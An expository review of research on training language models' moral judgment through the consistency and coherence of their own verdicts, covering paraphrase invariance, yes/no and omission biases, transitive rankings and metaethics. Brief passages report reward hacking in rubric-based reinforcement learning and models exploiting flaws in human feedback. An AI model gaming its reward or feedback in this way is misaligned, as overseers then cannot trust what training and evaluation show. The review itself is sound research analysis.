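# Consistency and Coherence as a Training Signal for Moral Judgment in Language Models

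## Why moral judgment lacks an answer key and what consistency offers instead

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions. People ask them moral questions, such as whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth or whether a lie on a job application is excusable. A moral verdict is a model's answer to such a question about a case, such as "wrong", "permissible" or "A is worse than B". Developers usually improve a model's answers by comparing them with answers they already trust. For many moral questions nobody has such answers, so some researchers propose comparing the model's verdicts with one another and training the model to reduce conflicts between them.

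### How a model learns what to answer

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across much of the written internet. A pretrained model does little more than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

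That further training is called tuning, or post-training, and Lambert divides it into three methods. In instruction tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The main model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The best-known version of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right. Here, a label is an answer from outside the model that training treats as correct. A reward is a numerical score for an answer the model has produced, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

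Models contain a good deal of moral content before any tuning. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pretrained models have separate internal directions for all five categories in moral foundations theory, a psychological account of moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. Tuning changed this structure but did not create it. This matters for training a model on its own moral judgments, because the model needs some judgments to start from.

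### Where checkable rewards run out

Mathematics and code suit verifiable rewards because a program can settle whether an answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual checks: proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, which accept a proof only if every step follows, and unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare what it does with what it ought to do. Training then pushes the model to maximise

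$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $y$ is the model's answer, $y^*$ is the known correct answer, and "verify" scores whether $y$ passes a check against $y^*$. The other term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The check can still be wrong, since code sometimes passes its tests without being correct. But the reward doesn't rely on a learned prediction of what people would like.

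For a moral dilemma, it is unclear what $y^*$ should be. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests moral reasoning on 1,000 dilemmas, using some 23,000 grading criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. A criterion might be whether the reasoning identifies a relevant consideration. To check that the criteria did not favour a side, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, with no statistically significant difference. This was the intended result, because the benchmark is meant to grade the reasoning and leave the conclusion open. A reward built on these criteria would therefore be about the same for well-argued answers on either side.

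Developers use rubrics of this kind as rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys efforts to use them to extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer. But a rubric score is still a proxy for quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way it fails, in which the model that applies the rubric during training rewards answers that a stronger panel of graders rejects.

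Human labels are the other obvious source of answers, but they record what the labellers think. If the labellers are wrong, the model may learn the error. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that models can mimic mistakes in human demonstrations and exploit flaws in human feedback. Labellers with different values will also disagree, and then someone has to decide whose labels count. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) start from the premise that people hold divergent values, so which moral target a model should aim at is still an open question.

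Moral questions may still have answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), people disagree in virtually every field, including fields where no one doubts that there are facts. Some moral disputes may also come down to disputes about non-moral facts. And some moral questions are easy. MoralChoice, a set of test scenarios, contains 587 cases with little ambiguity and 680 highly ambiguous ones, and an answer key for the easy cases is feasible. No such key exists for the contested cases, which are often the ones people want advice on.

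### Four verdicts on two cases

Suppose a landlord notices that a departing tenant has overpaid by £200, and keeps the money without mentioning it. A waiter sees that a customer has mistakenly left a £50 note instead of a £5 note, and keeps it. Someone asks a model to judge each case twice, in different words, and gets four verdicts.

| Case | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord keeps the overpayment | wrong | permissible |
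| Waiter keeps the £50 note | wrong | wrong |

The two verdicts about the landlord contradict each other, because they judge the same act under different descriptions and one act cannot be both wrong and permissible. At least one of them must therefore be mistaken, and we can tell this without taking a view on the ethics of overpayments. The verdicts about the waiter don't contradict each other, but both could still be mistaken.

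Developers can use this observation to train a model with a label-free signal, which is a reward or target they compute from the model's own outputs. In the simplest version, the model's answer to the second wording replaces $y^*$ in the formula above, and the reward is high when the two answers match.

The model can resolve the conflict by changing its second verdict on the landlord to "wrong" or its first to "permissible", and either change earns the same reward. If keeping the money is in fact wrong in both cases, the model began with three correct verdicts out of four. Changing the second landlord verdict makes all four correct, while changing the first leaves only two correct. Four verdicts with two options each allow sixteen combinations. Requiring the same verdict whenever the same case appears leaves four combinations, and at most one of them is correct on every verdict.

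Libert and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They describe structural requirements on verdicts as the minimum for alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on human norms, values or intentions), not its target. A model has to meet them before it can reliably follow any moral outlook, but meeting them does not show that its outlook is a good one. They tested nine leading models on three dilemmas in which they counted neither option as correct, and no model met the requirements across all three. They also acknowledge that one requirement has moral content. A model should not choose an option when there is another that every stakeholder prefers and every relevant authority permits.

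### Consistency, coherence and correctness

Consistency is the absence of conflict among verdicts under a stated rule. The rule matters. Under "the same case gets the same verdict", a model that condemns the waiter and excuses the landlord, in both wordings, is perfectly consistent, because these are two cases. A rule that like cases get like verdicts would count this as a conflict. But then someone has to decide which cases are alike, and that is already partly a moral question. (Is a landlord's duty to a tenant the same as a waiter's to a customer?)

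Coherence is a stronger condition than consistency because it also requires the verdicts to support or predict one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces philosophers' attempts to define coherence for beliefs in general. A. C. Ewing required each belief in a coherent set to follow logically from the rest, which is too strict. Suppose we believe that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and that he deposited a large sum the next day. None of these beliefs follows from the other two, yet they clearly support one another. C. I. Lewis asked only that the rest of the set make each belief more probable. Laurence BonJour added other criteria, including the number and strength of the inferential links between beliefs and the absence of unexplained anomalies. Lewis's version is the easiest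 to apply to language models, which already assign probabilities to answers. Wen and colleagues' method, internal coherence maximization, searches among other things for labels that a model can predict from one another.

Coherence can give a reason to prefer one repair when consistency doesn't. The landlord and the waiter both keep money that someone gave them by mistake, so a verdict of "wrong" for the waiter lends some support to the same verdict for the landlord. Four verdicts of "wrong" therefore fit together better than a split. But so do four verdicts of "permissible", since they all follow from the principle that whoever receives money by mistake may keep it.

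A verdict is correct if it is right by some standard other than its fit with the model's other verdicts. Verdicts can be consistent without being correct, and this is easiest to measure on a question that has an answer key. Wen and colleagues gave five people pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked them which one the man had written. The resulting labels were perfectly consistent, but they were right 60% of the time on the test posts, where guessing would give 50%.

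Training on moral material can also make a model more consistent while leaving it no better, or even slightly worse, on questions with a reference answer. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model to argue about dilemmas, with the model itself judging which arguments were better. Before training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous scenarios, compared with 6.6% afterwards. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The training rewarded argument quality, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of rewarding consistency.

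Coherent beliefs can also be false. The belief that John committed the robbery fits the other three beliefs about him very well, but he may be innocent. He may have been walking home past the scene, and he may have sold his car the day after. Likewise, if keeping the money is wrong, the four "permissible" verdicts support one another but are all mistaken.

### What "correct" means for a moral verdict

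The standard for a correct moral judgment depends on one's metaethics, meaning one's view of what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true.

Robust moral realists hold that a verdict is correct when it matches a moral fact that holds whatever anyone thinks. Enoch defends a view of this kind in *Taking Morality Seriously*, where moral truths are objective and universal and do not reduce to natural ones. Dancy (2011) writes in *Moral realism* that people cannot make an act right by agreeing that it is right, just as they cannot make a bomb safe by agreeing that it is safe. Presumably a model cannot make its verdict correct by agreeing with itself either.

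Constructivists hold that a moral verdict is correct when rational agents would accept it under the right conditions of deliberation. Christine Korsgaard, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), contrasts this view with realism. Realists think a procedure for answering moral questions is correct because it tracks independent truths, while constructivists think those questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. Some constructivists use reflective equilibrium as their procedure, which means adjusting judgments about cases and general principles until they fit together. In that version, coherence is part of what makes a verdict correct, though it is still an open question whether a model's training amounts to the right sort of adjustment.

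Expressivists hold that a moral claim expresses an attitude, such as disapproval or commitment, while the other two views treat it as a report or a result of reasoning. Many philosophers accept a minimal notion of truth, on which "it is true that cruelty is wrong" only reasserts that cruelty is wrong. An expressivist who accepts this notion can still call a model's verdict correct, and in doing so endorses it.

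None of these positions equates correctness with a model merely agreeing with itself, so each allows that a model could be coherent and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two forms of this worry that critics of coherence theories have raised. The isolation objection is that coherence is internal to a system of beliefs, so it is hard to see how it could be a guide to anything outside that system. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent system there are conceivably others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. Labeling every case "wrong" and labeling every case "permissible" are a simple example of two such systems.

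*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that several methods that use no task labels, including internal coherence maximization, have matched training on true labels in experiments. Confirming such a match requires an answer key, which contested moral questions lack. It therefore remains unclear whether removing incoherence from a model's moral verdicts leads it toward correct verdicts or only toward one coherent view among many.

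## The same case in different words

A model has paraphrase invariance if it gives the same verdict to descriptions that differ only in wording. A model that calls the landlord's act "wrong" in one wording and "permissible" in another lacks it. Researchers also test for other kinds of invariance by making other changes that they think should not affect the verdict.

| What changes | Example | Common score |
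|---|---|---|
| Wording | "keeps the extra £200" / "does not return the extra £200" | Share of pairs with matching verdicts |
| Order of the options | "Wrong or permissible?" / "Permissible or wrong?" | Share of cases in which the verdict flips |
| Direction of the question | "Do you approve?" / "Do you oppose?" | Gap between the approval rates under the two questions |
| Language | The case in English / in Swahili | Spread of the model's choices across languages |
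| A detail about a person | The tenant is Polish / is Nigerian | Share of cases in which at least one version gets a different verdict |

The simplest score is a flip rate. If $v(x)$ is the model's verdict on case $x$, and $t(x)$ is the changed version of the case, then over $n$ cases

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[v(x_i)\neq v(t(x_i))\big]$$

The term inside the sum is 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 when they match. Developers can use $1-F$ directly as a signal that needs no labels.

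Some flips have nothing to do with the change in wording. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. If a model answers "wrong" 80% of the time, whatever the wording, two of its answers will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A flip rate therefore means little without the rate for the identical question asked twice.

### Early measurements

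MoralChoice deals with this randomness by comparing probabilities instead of single answers. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, wrote 680 ambiguous scenarios and 687 clear ones (De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used 587 of the clear ones). Each scenario offers two actions, such as helping a terminally ill mother to die or refusing. They put every scenario to 28 models in six forms, made from three question templates and both orders of the options, and sampled each form five or ten times. A model's consistency on a scenario is

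$$1-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{z=1}^{6} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_z \,\|\, \bar{p}\big)$$

where $p_z$ is how the model divides its choices between the two actions under form $z$, $\bar{p}$ is the average over all six forms, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the distance between them in bits. A model that answers identically under every form scores 1. If it firmly picks one action under three forms and the other action under the remaining three, it scores 0. A single dissenting form out of six already brings the score down to 0.35.

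A model that splits evenly between the actions under all six forms also scores 1 despite favoring neither, so Scherrer and colleagues measured uncertainty separately. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Three small OpenAI models were confident under each form but changed their answer with the form. Scherrer and colleagues read the responses and traced these changes to the order of the options and differences between the templates.

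*SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) measures the consistency of free-text answers. A language model wrote five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions, and 11 models answered the resulting 50,000 questions. A language model then stated the "rule of thumb" behind each answer, for instance that one should return money received by mistake. SaGE compares the answers, or the rules, by meaning and turns their similarity into a score, with higher scores meaning more consistency. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest score for its answers, 0.681, ahead of GPT-4 at 0.641. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.478 for its rules, below the much smaller Llama 2 13B at 0.575, so the ranking depends on whether one compares answers or rules. Because the scores are based on similarity, 0.681 doesn't mean that a third of the verdicts flipped. Humans also didn't check all the paraphrases, so some may have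 changed the question.

Bonagiri and colleagues also ran SaGE on two tests that do have answer keys, and found no significant correlation between consistency and accuracy. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, accuracy rose from 31% to 71% between the smallest and largest models of one family, while the SaGE score fell from 0.164 to 0.146.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) is the widest test across languages. In each scenario, a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups, and the model chooses which to save. The groups differ in species, number, age, sex, fitness or social status. Jin and colleagues wrote 460 scenarios in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented the options in both orders to 19 models. For each language, they recorded how often a model spared humans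 over pets, the young over the old, and so on. The standard deviation of these preferences across languages ranged from 14.7 for the most consistent model to 24.7 for the least. In most languages, Llama 3.1 70B always favoured humans over animals, but it gave animals more weight in a group of languages that included Georgian and Filipino. Translation errors may explain some of the variation, though Jin and colleagues had workers check the translations in 44 languages.

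They also tested five paraphrases on two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. At least four of the five got the same answer in 75.9% of cases. In the other quarter or so, two or more wordings got a different answer from the others, even though the task was only to pick one of two groups.

### Yes, no and doing nothing

People are also sensitive to wording, so a model's flip rate should be compared with a human baseline. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first of four studies, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, 285 Americans and the four models judged 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. The models tended to answer "no" even when a question was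 replaced with a logically equivalent one for which the same judgment required a "yes". People's answers changed somewhat with the wording but did not lean toward "no". A second study with 474 people and reworded dilemmas gave the same result, as did a third with everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

In the dilemmas, both people and models showed omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, but the models showed it more strongly. People didn't show this bias on every kind of question. 404 Media gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job they hate that helps a lot of people. On questions like this, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act.

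People's moral judgments show order effects too. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which tests whether models' rankings of values are coherent, cites psychological studies of both order and wording effects in people.

In the fourth study by Cheung and colleagues, the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 showed both the lean toward "no" and the omission bias, while the pretrained version and a version tuned on data from psychology experiments showed neither. Developers had tuned the chat version toward behaviour that people rated as good, so these ratings apparently fail to catch the two biases and may create them.

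A model that tends to answer "no" may favour a particular verdict, the word "no", or the position in which "no" appears. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates these tendencies using 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas and ten frontier models. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model favours an action when "yes" is the answer that favours it, and $p_-$ the same probability when "no" is the answer that favours it. The bias is $b = p_+ - p_-$. A model that favours the action equally often under both wordings has $b = 0$, and one that always answers "no" has $b = -1$. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91. By also reversing the order in which "yes" and "no" appeared, Huang split this into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position.

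GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning appeared nearly unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and balanced everything else, the model leaned toward the affirmative verdict by 0.42. Labels can also affect answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers are highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

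The simplest way to avoid these problems is to let the model answer in its own words and have a second model record the decision. Huang found that 97.5% of such answers committed to a course of action, and that recording models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the answers both had scored. So a reward for matching yes/no answers would partly train away a verbal habit, which is worth doing but wouldn't necessarily change the model's moral views.

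Huang's results also explain why an easy test can make a model look robust. Write $\theta$ for how strongly the model favours an action, from −1 to 1, $m$ for how far the form of the question pushes it, and $s$ for how gradually its answer changes as $\theta$ changes. The two probabilities are then

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Take $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.1$. At $\theta = 0$, where the model is torn, the form of the question moves the probability from 0.12 to 0.88. At $\theta = 0.8$ both probabilities are above 0.99 and the push is invisible. Huang found that Gemini 3 Flash had a small average bias partly because only three of the dilemmas were close calls for it. The signal from inconsistency is therefore strongest on contested cases, which are also the ones without an answer key.

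### Recent models and personal details

A very small test suggests that recent models handle plain rewording well. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, each with its reasoning mode off and on. Only ten of the scenarios came as paraphrase pairs. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs in both modes. Claude and DeepSeek matched on all ten without reasoning and on nine with it.

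Madur puts the uncertainty on each score at about ±0.20. A model that changes its answer on one pair in five would still score ten out of ten about 11% of the time. The pairs may also have been easy, since all five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios when reasoning was off. The results are consistent with a real improvement since 2023, but they can't show how large it is.

The same test included ten triplets, each made up of three versions of one scenario that differed in a detail such as race, religion or age. Madur counted a triplet as inconsistent if any version got a different verdict. With reasoning, the number of inconsistent triplets fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one. The count doesn't show which group got the harsher verdict. The amount of reasoning varied widely, from an average of 33 tokens per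 answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

Larger tests find more sensitivity to personal details. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in four dilemmas that varied protected attributes, and found significant biases in all nine of their models. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), models choose between two patients, and the flip rate records how often the choice moves to Person B. For GPT-5-mini the flip rate on race was 0.61 with neutral wording and 0.92 with moralized wording. The design of the test mattered just as much. In a paired design, race raised the share of choices for Person B by 0.45, but when the model answered each version independently the rise was only 0.05. (A reward computed from one design might do little for behaviour in the other.)

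### Who decides that two cases are the same

All these scores require someone to decide which differences don't matter. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst must choose how to weight the forms of a question, and that different weights can lead to different conclusions about the model. The order of two options is an easy case, because hardly anyone thinks that listing an act first makes it permissible.

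Other entries on the list are less safe. Huang treats "approve" and "oppose" as opposites, but a person with no view on an act could say "no" to both without contradiction. Jin and colleagues score a model by how closely it matches the preferences of the people who speak each language. These preferences differ from country to country, so a model with a perfect score would change its verdicts with the language. Those changes would count as failures under a rule of invariance.

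Personal details raise the same difficulty. *Same Facts, Different Updates* varies race and also whether a patient is a caregiver. Few people would defend allocating treatment by race, but many think that a patient with small children has some extra claim to it. The narrator can matter as well. van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 129,156 judgments from four models and found that judgments on 37.9% of dilemmas withstood superficial changes but flipped with the point of view. A sensible reader might discount a first-person account because it comes from an interested party, so such a flip is not necessarily a defect, even if the facts are the same.

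The difference between acting and not acting is harder still. Even "keeps the extra £200" and "does not return the extra £200" differ in this way, because the first sounds like an action and the second like an omission. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) test this difference in *OMIT the Action*. In one of their scenarios, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for the driver's go-ahead, and the question is whether to give it. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias. Across 218 such pairs, the rate of omission bias in eight models ranged from 6.3% to 55%.

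Some of these double refusals are surely mistakes. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends surgery if it is already scheduled but advises against scheduling it if it isn't, though the patient's condition is the same. But many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and they can refuse on principle to intervene in either version, at least when the outcomes are about equally bad. The two versions also differ because stopping the friend means overriding a decision he has already made.

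The design of the test leaves little room for this view. To find contested scenarios, Lee and colleagues had a language model answer as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral theorist. They assumed that anyone who applies a theory consistently will favour the same outcome in both versions, so a Kantian who answered "no" twice didn't count as having a position. They then kept only scenarios in which at least two of the theorists favoured opposite outcomes. Omission bias averaged about 30% in those scenarios and 12% in a sample of the discarded ones, so it was more common where a policy of not intervening is easier to defend. *A moral Turing test* goes further and uses the term "framing effect" for people's greater reluctance to push a man off a footbridge than to sacrifice one person in the standard trolley case, although many philosophers think pushing him is a different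 and worse act.

Distance works the same way. A model might judge it wrong to let a child drown in a nearby pond to save a £200 pair of shoes, but permissible to keep £200 that would save a child abroad. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference. If he is right and the cases differ in no other way, the two verdicts conflict. His critics reply that the cases do differ in other ways: the passer-by may be the only person who can help, the donation may fail, and there will be another child to save tomorrow. A researcher can rewrite the cases so that they differ only in distance, but the verdicts then conflict only if distance alone doesn't matter, which is itself a moral claim.

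A check of this kind can therefore act as a label even when no one has labelled either case, because the researcher supplies the claim that the two are equivalent. Suppose the researcher declares the pond and the donation equivalent, and the model is much more confident in its verdict on the pond. Training for agreement will then tend to push the donation verdict to "wrong", as if the training data had included that answer. If the model were more confident about the donation, the same rule would push it toward judging that it is acceptable to let the nearby child drown.

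Researchers can restrict the check to changes that almost everyone considers irrelevant, such as the order of the options. The hidden label is then uncontroversial, but a model can't learn anything about omissions or distance from the check. Researchers could also ask the model which cases are alike. That would avoid an outside label, but the model's answer would itself be a moral judgment and could be wrong.

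## Transitive rankings of moral wrongs

To test whether a model ranks moral wrongs consistently, a researcher asks it which of two acts is morally worse, repeats the question for other pairs, and checks whether the answers fit into a single order. Unlike a test of paraphrase invariance, this doesn't require the researcher to decide that two descriptions are of the same case.

They fit only if they are transitive: if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. A ranking also needs completeness, which means that for any two acts the model judges one of them worse or both equally bad. When verdicts on a finite set of acts meet both conditions, we can give each act $x$ a number $u(x)$ such that

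$$x \text{ is at least as bad as } y \iff u(x) \ge u(y)$$

Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 300, 2, 1 represent the same ranking. If the verdicts form a cycle, no numbers can represent them, because $u(A)$ would have to be greater than itself.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues report a cycle in the moral rankings of both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The three acts are a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general saying in public that he would never buy an American product. In the order the paper lists the cycle, the models judged the interruption worse than the insult, the insult worse than the general's remark, and the general's remark worse than the interruption.

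Reversing any one of the three verdicts makes the set transitive.

| Verdict reversed | Resulting ranking, worst first |
|---|---|
| The general's remark is worse than the interruption | Interruption, insult, general's remark |
| The interruption is worse than the insult | Insult, general's remark, interruption |
| The insult is worse than the general's remark | General's remark, interruption, insult |

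Each repair keeps two of the original verdicts and puts a different act on top. Transitivity gives no reason to prefer one repair over another. Any of these rankings would also remain transitive if its order were completely reversed. A developer could reverse whichever verdict the model is least sure of, but that helps only if the model tends to be less confident in its incorrect verdicts.

The smallest repair may also miss the best ranking. About 30 people had rated each act for wrongness on a five-point scale, and gave the insult 3.3, the interruption 2.8 and the general's remark 2.5. This order isn't in the table, because reaching it from the cycle takes two reversals. The ratings may not be right, but if they are, a method that makes as few changes as possible would never find the right ranking.

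### The money pump

Philosophers and economists have a standard argument that cyclic preferences are irrational. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with an academic in 1955 who is choosing between three contracts: a full professorship at 5,000 dollars (A), an associate professorship at 5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at 6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, since each step up in prestige costs only a little money, but prefers C to A because it pays so much more. A corrupt dean can exploit this:

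1. The academic holds A and pays the dean 20 dollars to swap it for C.
2. The academic pays another 20 dollars to swap C for B.
3. The academic pays another 20 dollars to swap B for A.

The academic now has the original contract and 60 dollars less, and the dean can start again. Gustafsson argues that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so they would give up something, however small, to get it. This needn't be money. Suppose a military planning system ranks attacking target A as morally worse than attacking B, B as worse than C, and C as worse than A. If it always switches to the lesser wrong, it will move from A to B to C and back to A, and it may accept a little extra harm at each switch.

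A common objection is that the academic should foresee the loss. Suppose only the last swap costs money. Someone who holds B will pay to get A back, so accepting B means ending up with A and less money. The academic prefers C to that, so an academic with foresight swaps A for C, stops there and pays nothing. Gustafsson concedes that foresight defeats the standard pump but argues that other versions still work. Earlier pumps designed for agents with foresight assumed that the agents would still expect to act rationally later, even at points they could reach only by acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a pump that avoids this assumption in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*.

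The argument is about choices, so a model that only answers questions loses nothing if its rankings are circular, though a model that acts on its answers might lose something. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work in which language models' intransitive preferences left them open to this sort of exploitation.

### Five models and seven principles

Wasson and colleagues tested how often models' moral verdicts form a transitive ranking. They used seven principles based on moral foundations theory: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. For each principle, they took six one-sentence descriptions of acts that violate it. They sorted the acts into six blocks from most to least severe, with one act per principle in each block. Each model compared all 21 pairs of acts within each block in both orders, answering "1" or "2" for the worse act.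 This gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons per model and 60 sets in total.

They read the probabilities that each model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first token, instead of sampling answers. This gave exact figures, but the models had to answer without reasoning first. It also ruled out Claude, which doesn't provide these probabilities.

A model that picks an act 70% of the time hasn't simply judged it worse, so the researchers needed a standard for when a set of probabilities counts as transitive. They used three:

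- **Weak utility model:** one ranking fits every pair, in the sense that the model chooses the higher-ranked act at least half the time.
- **High certainty model:** one ranking fits every pair, and the model follows it at least 90% of the time.
- **General random utility model:** the model may have many rankings and draw one at random for each answer. Each ranking is transitive, even if the answers taken together are not.

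A language model can meet the weak standard without fitting the general random utility model, and vice versa. Suppose it always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, but is evenly split between A and C. Its answers meet the weak standard with the ranking A, B, C. But no mix of rankings could produce them, because every ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C. Now suppose a language model draws equally often from the three repaired rankings in the table above. It will give each verdict in the original cycle two-thirds of the time, so it fails the weak standard even though every ranking it uses is transitive.

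| Model | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

These verdicts are far from random. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 comparisons (0.24%) are transitive, so a model that guessed would almost never pass the weak standard. But most of the rankings are weak, and many sets have no transitive ranking.

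People did better on a similar test. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025) found that all 28 participants' choices were consistent with both the weak and the random utility models, though the strict utility model fit people poorly too. The comparison is somewhat unfair to language models, because researchers have to estimate a person's probabilities from repeated answers and allow for chance, while a language model's exact probabilities can fail by a tiny margin.

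More worryingly, Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons, one for each combination of model and severity block. Three of the four stable cases came from GPT-5.2. In one block, Grok initially ranked a woman swerving to run over a squirrel as the worst of the seven acts, and a man cancelling a blind date as soon as he sees the woman as the second least bad. Reversing the order swapped the two acts' ranks.

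Both of Grok's rankings were transitive, so transitivity is a weak guide to whether a model's choices depend on the acts. If the researchers always listed the seven acts in the same order, a model that always chose the first situation would get a perfect score for transitivity, and reversing the order would reverse its ranking.

### What averaging hides

Researchers often average a model's answers before describing its values. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five language models, all except Llama 4, satisfied both the weak and the random utility models. Those four ranked violations of physical care first and violations of loyalty last, as most people do.

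For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking matched none of the 12 sets that went into it. Gemini's average could come from a mix of rankings, though none of its individual sets could. The paper also reports that GPT-5.2's average ranking matched none of its sets, but the detailed results show that ranking in the fourth severity block, in both orders, so GPT-5.2 is a partial exception.

Averaging two sets of probabilities can also create a cycle, even when each set gives a transitive ranking. Suppose the probabilities that a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and A worse than C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in the other. From worst to least bad, the first set gives the ranking A, B, C and the second gives B, C, A. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which make A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

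Even the agreement about physical care and loyalty may reflect severity rather than principles. Human raters considered the physical-care violation more serious than the loyalty violation in every block, so a model that responded only to severity would put them in the same order.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested models on choices about money and on moral choices, such as whether it is better to tell a lie that saves a life or a truth that leads to a death. Models that reasoned before answering complied more often with the axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. Chat tuning may make models less transitive. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports that ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 were mostly transitive on choice tasks designed for people, and that only chat-tuned versions violated transitivity.

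### Several rankings in one model

Reasoning doesn't eliminate cycles, though. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models, several of which reason before answering. One of the four tasks used Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

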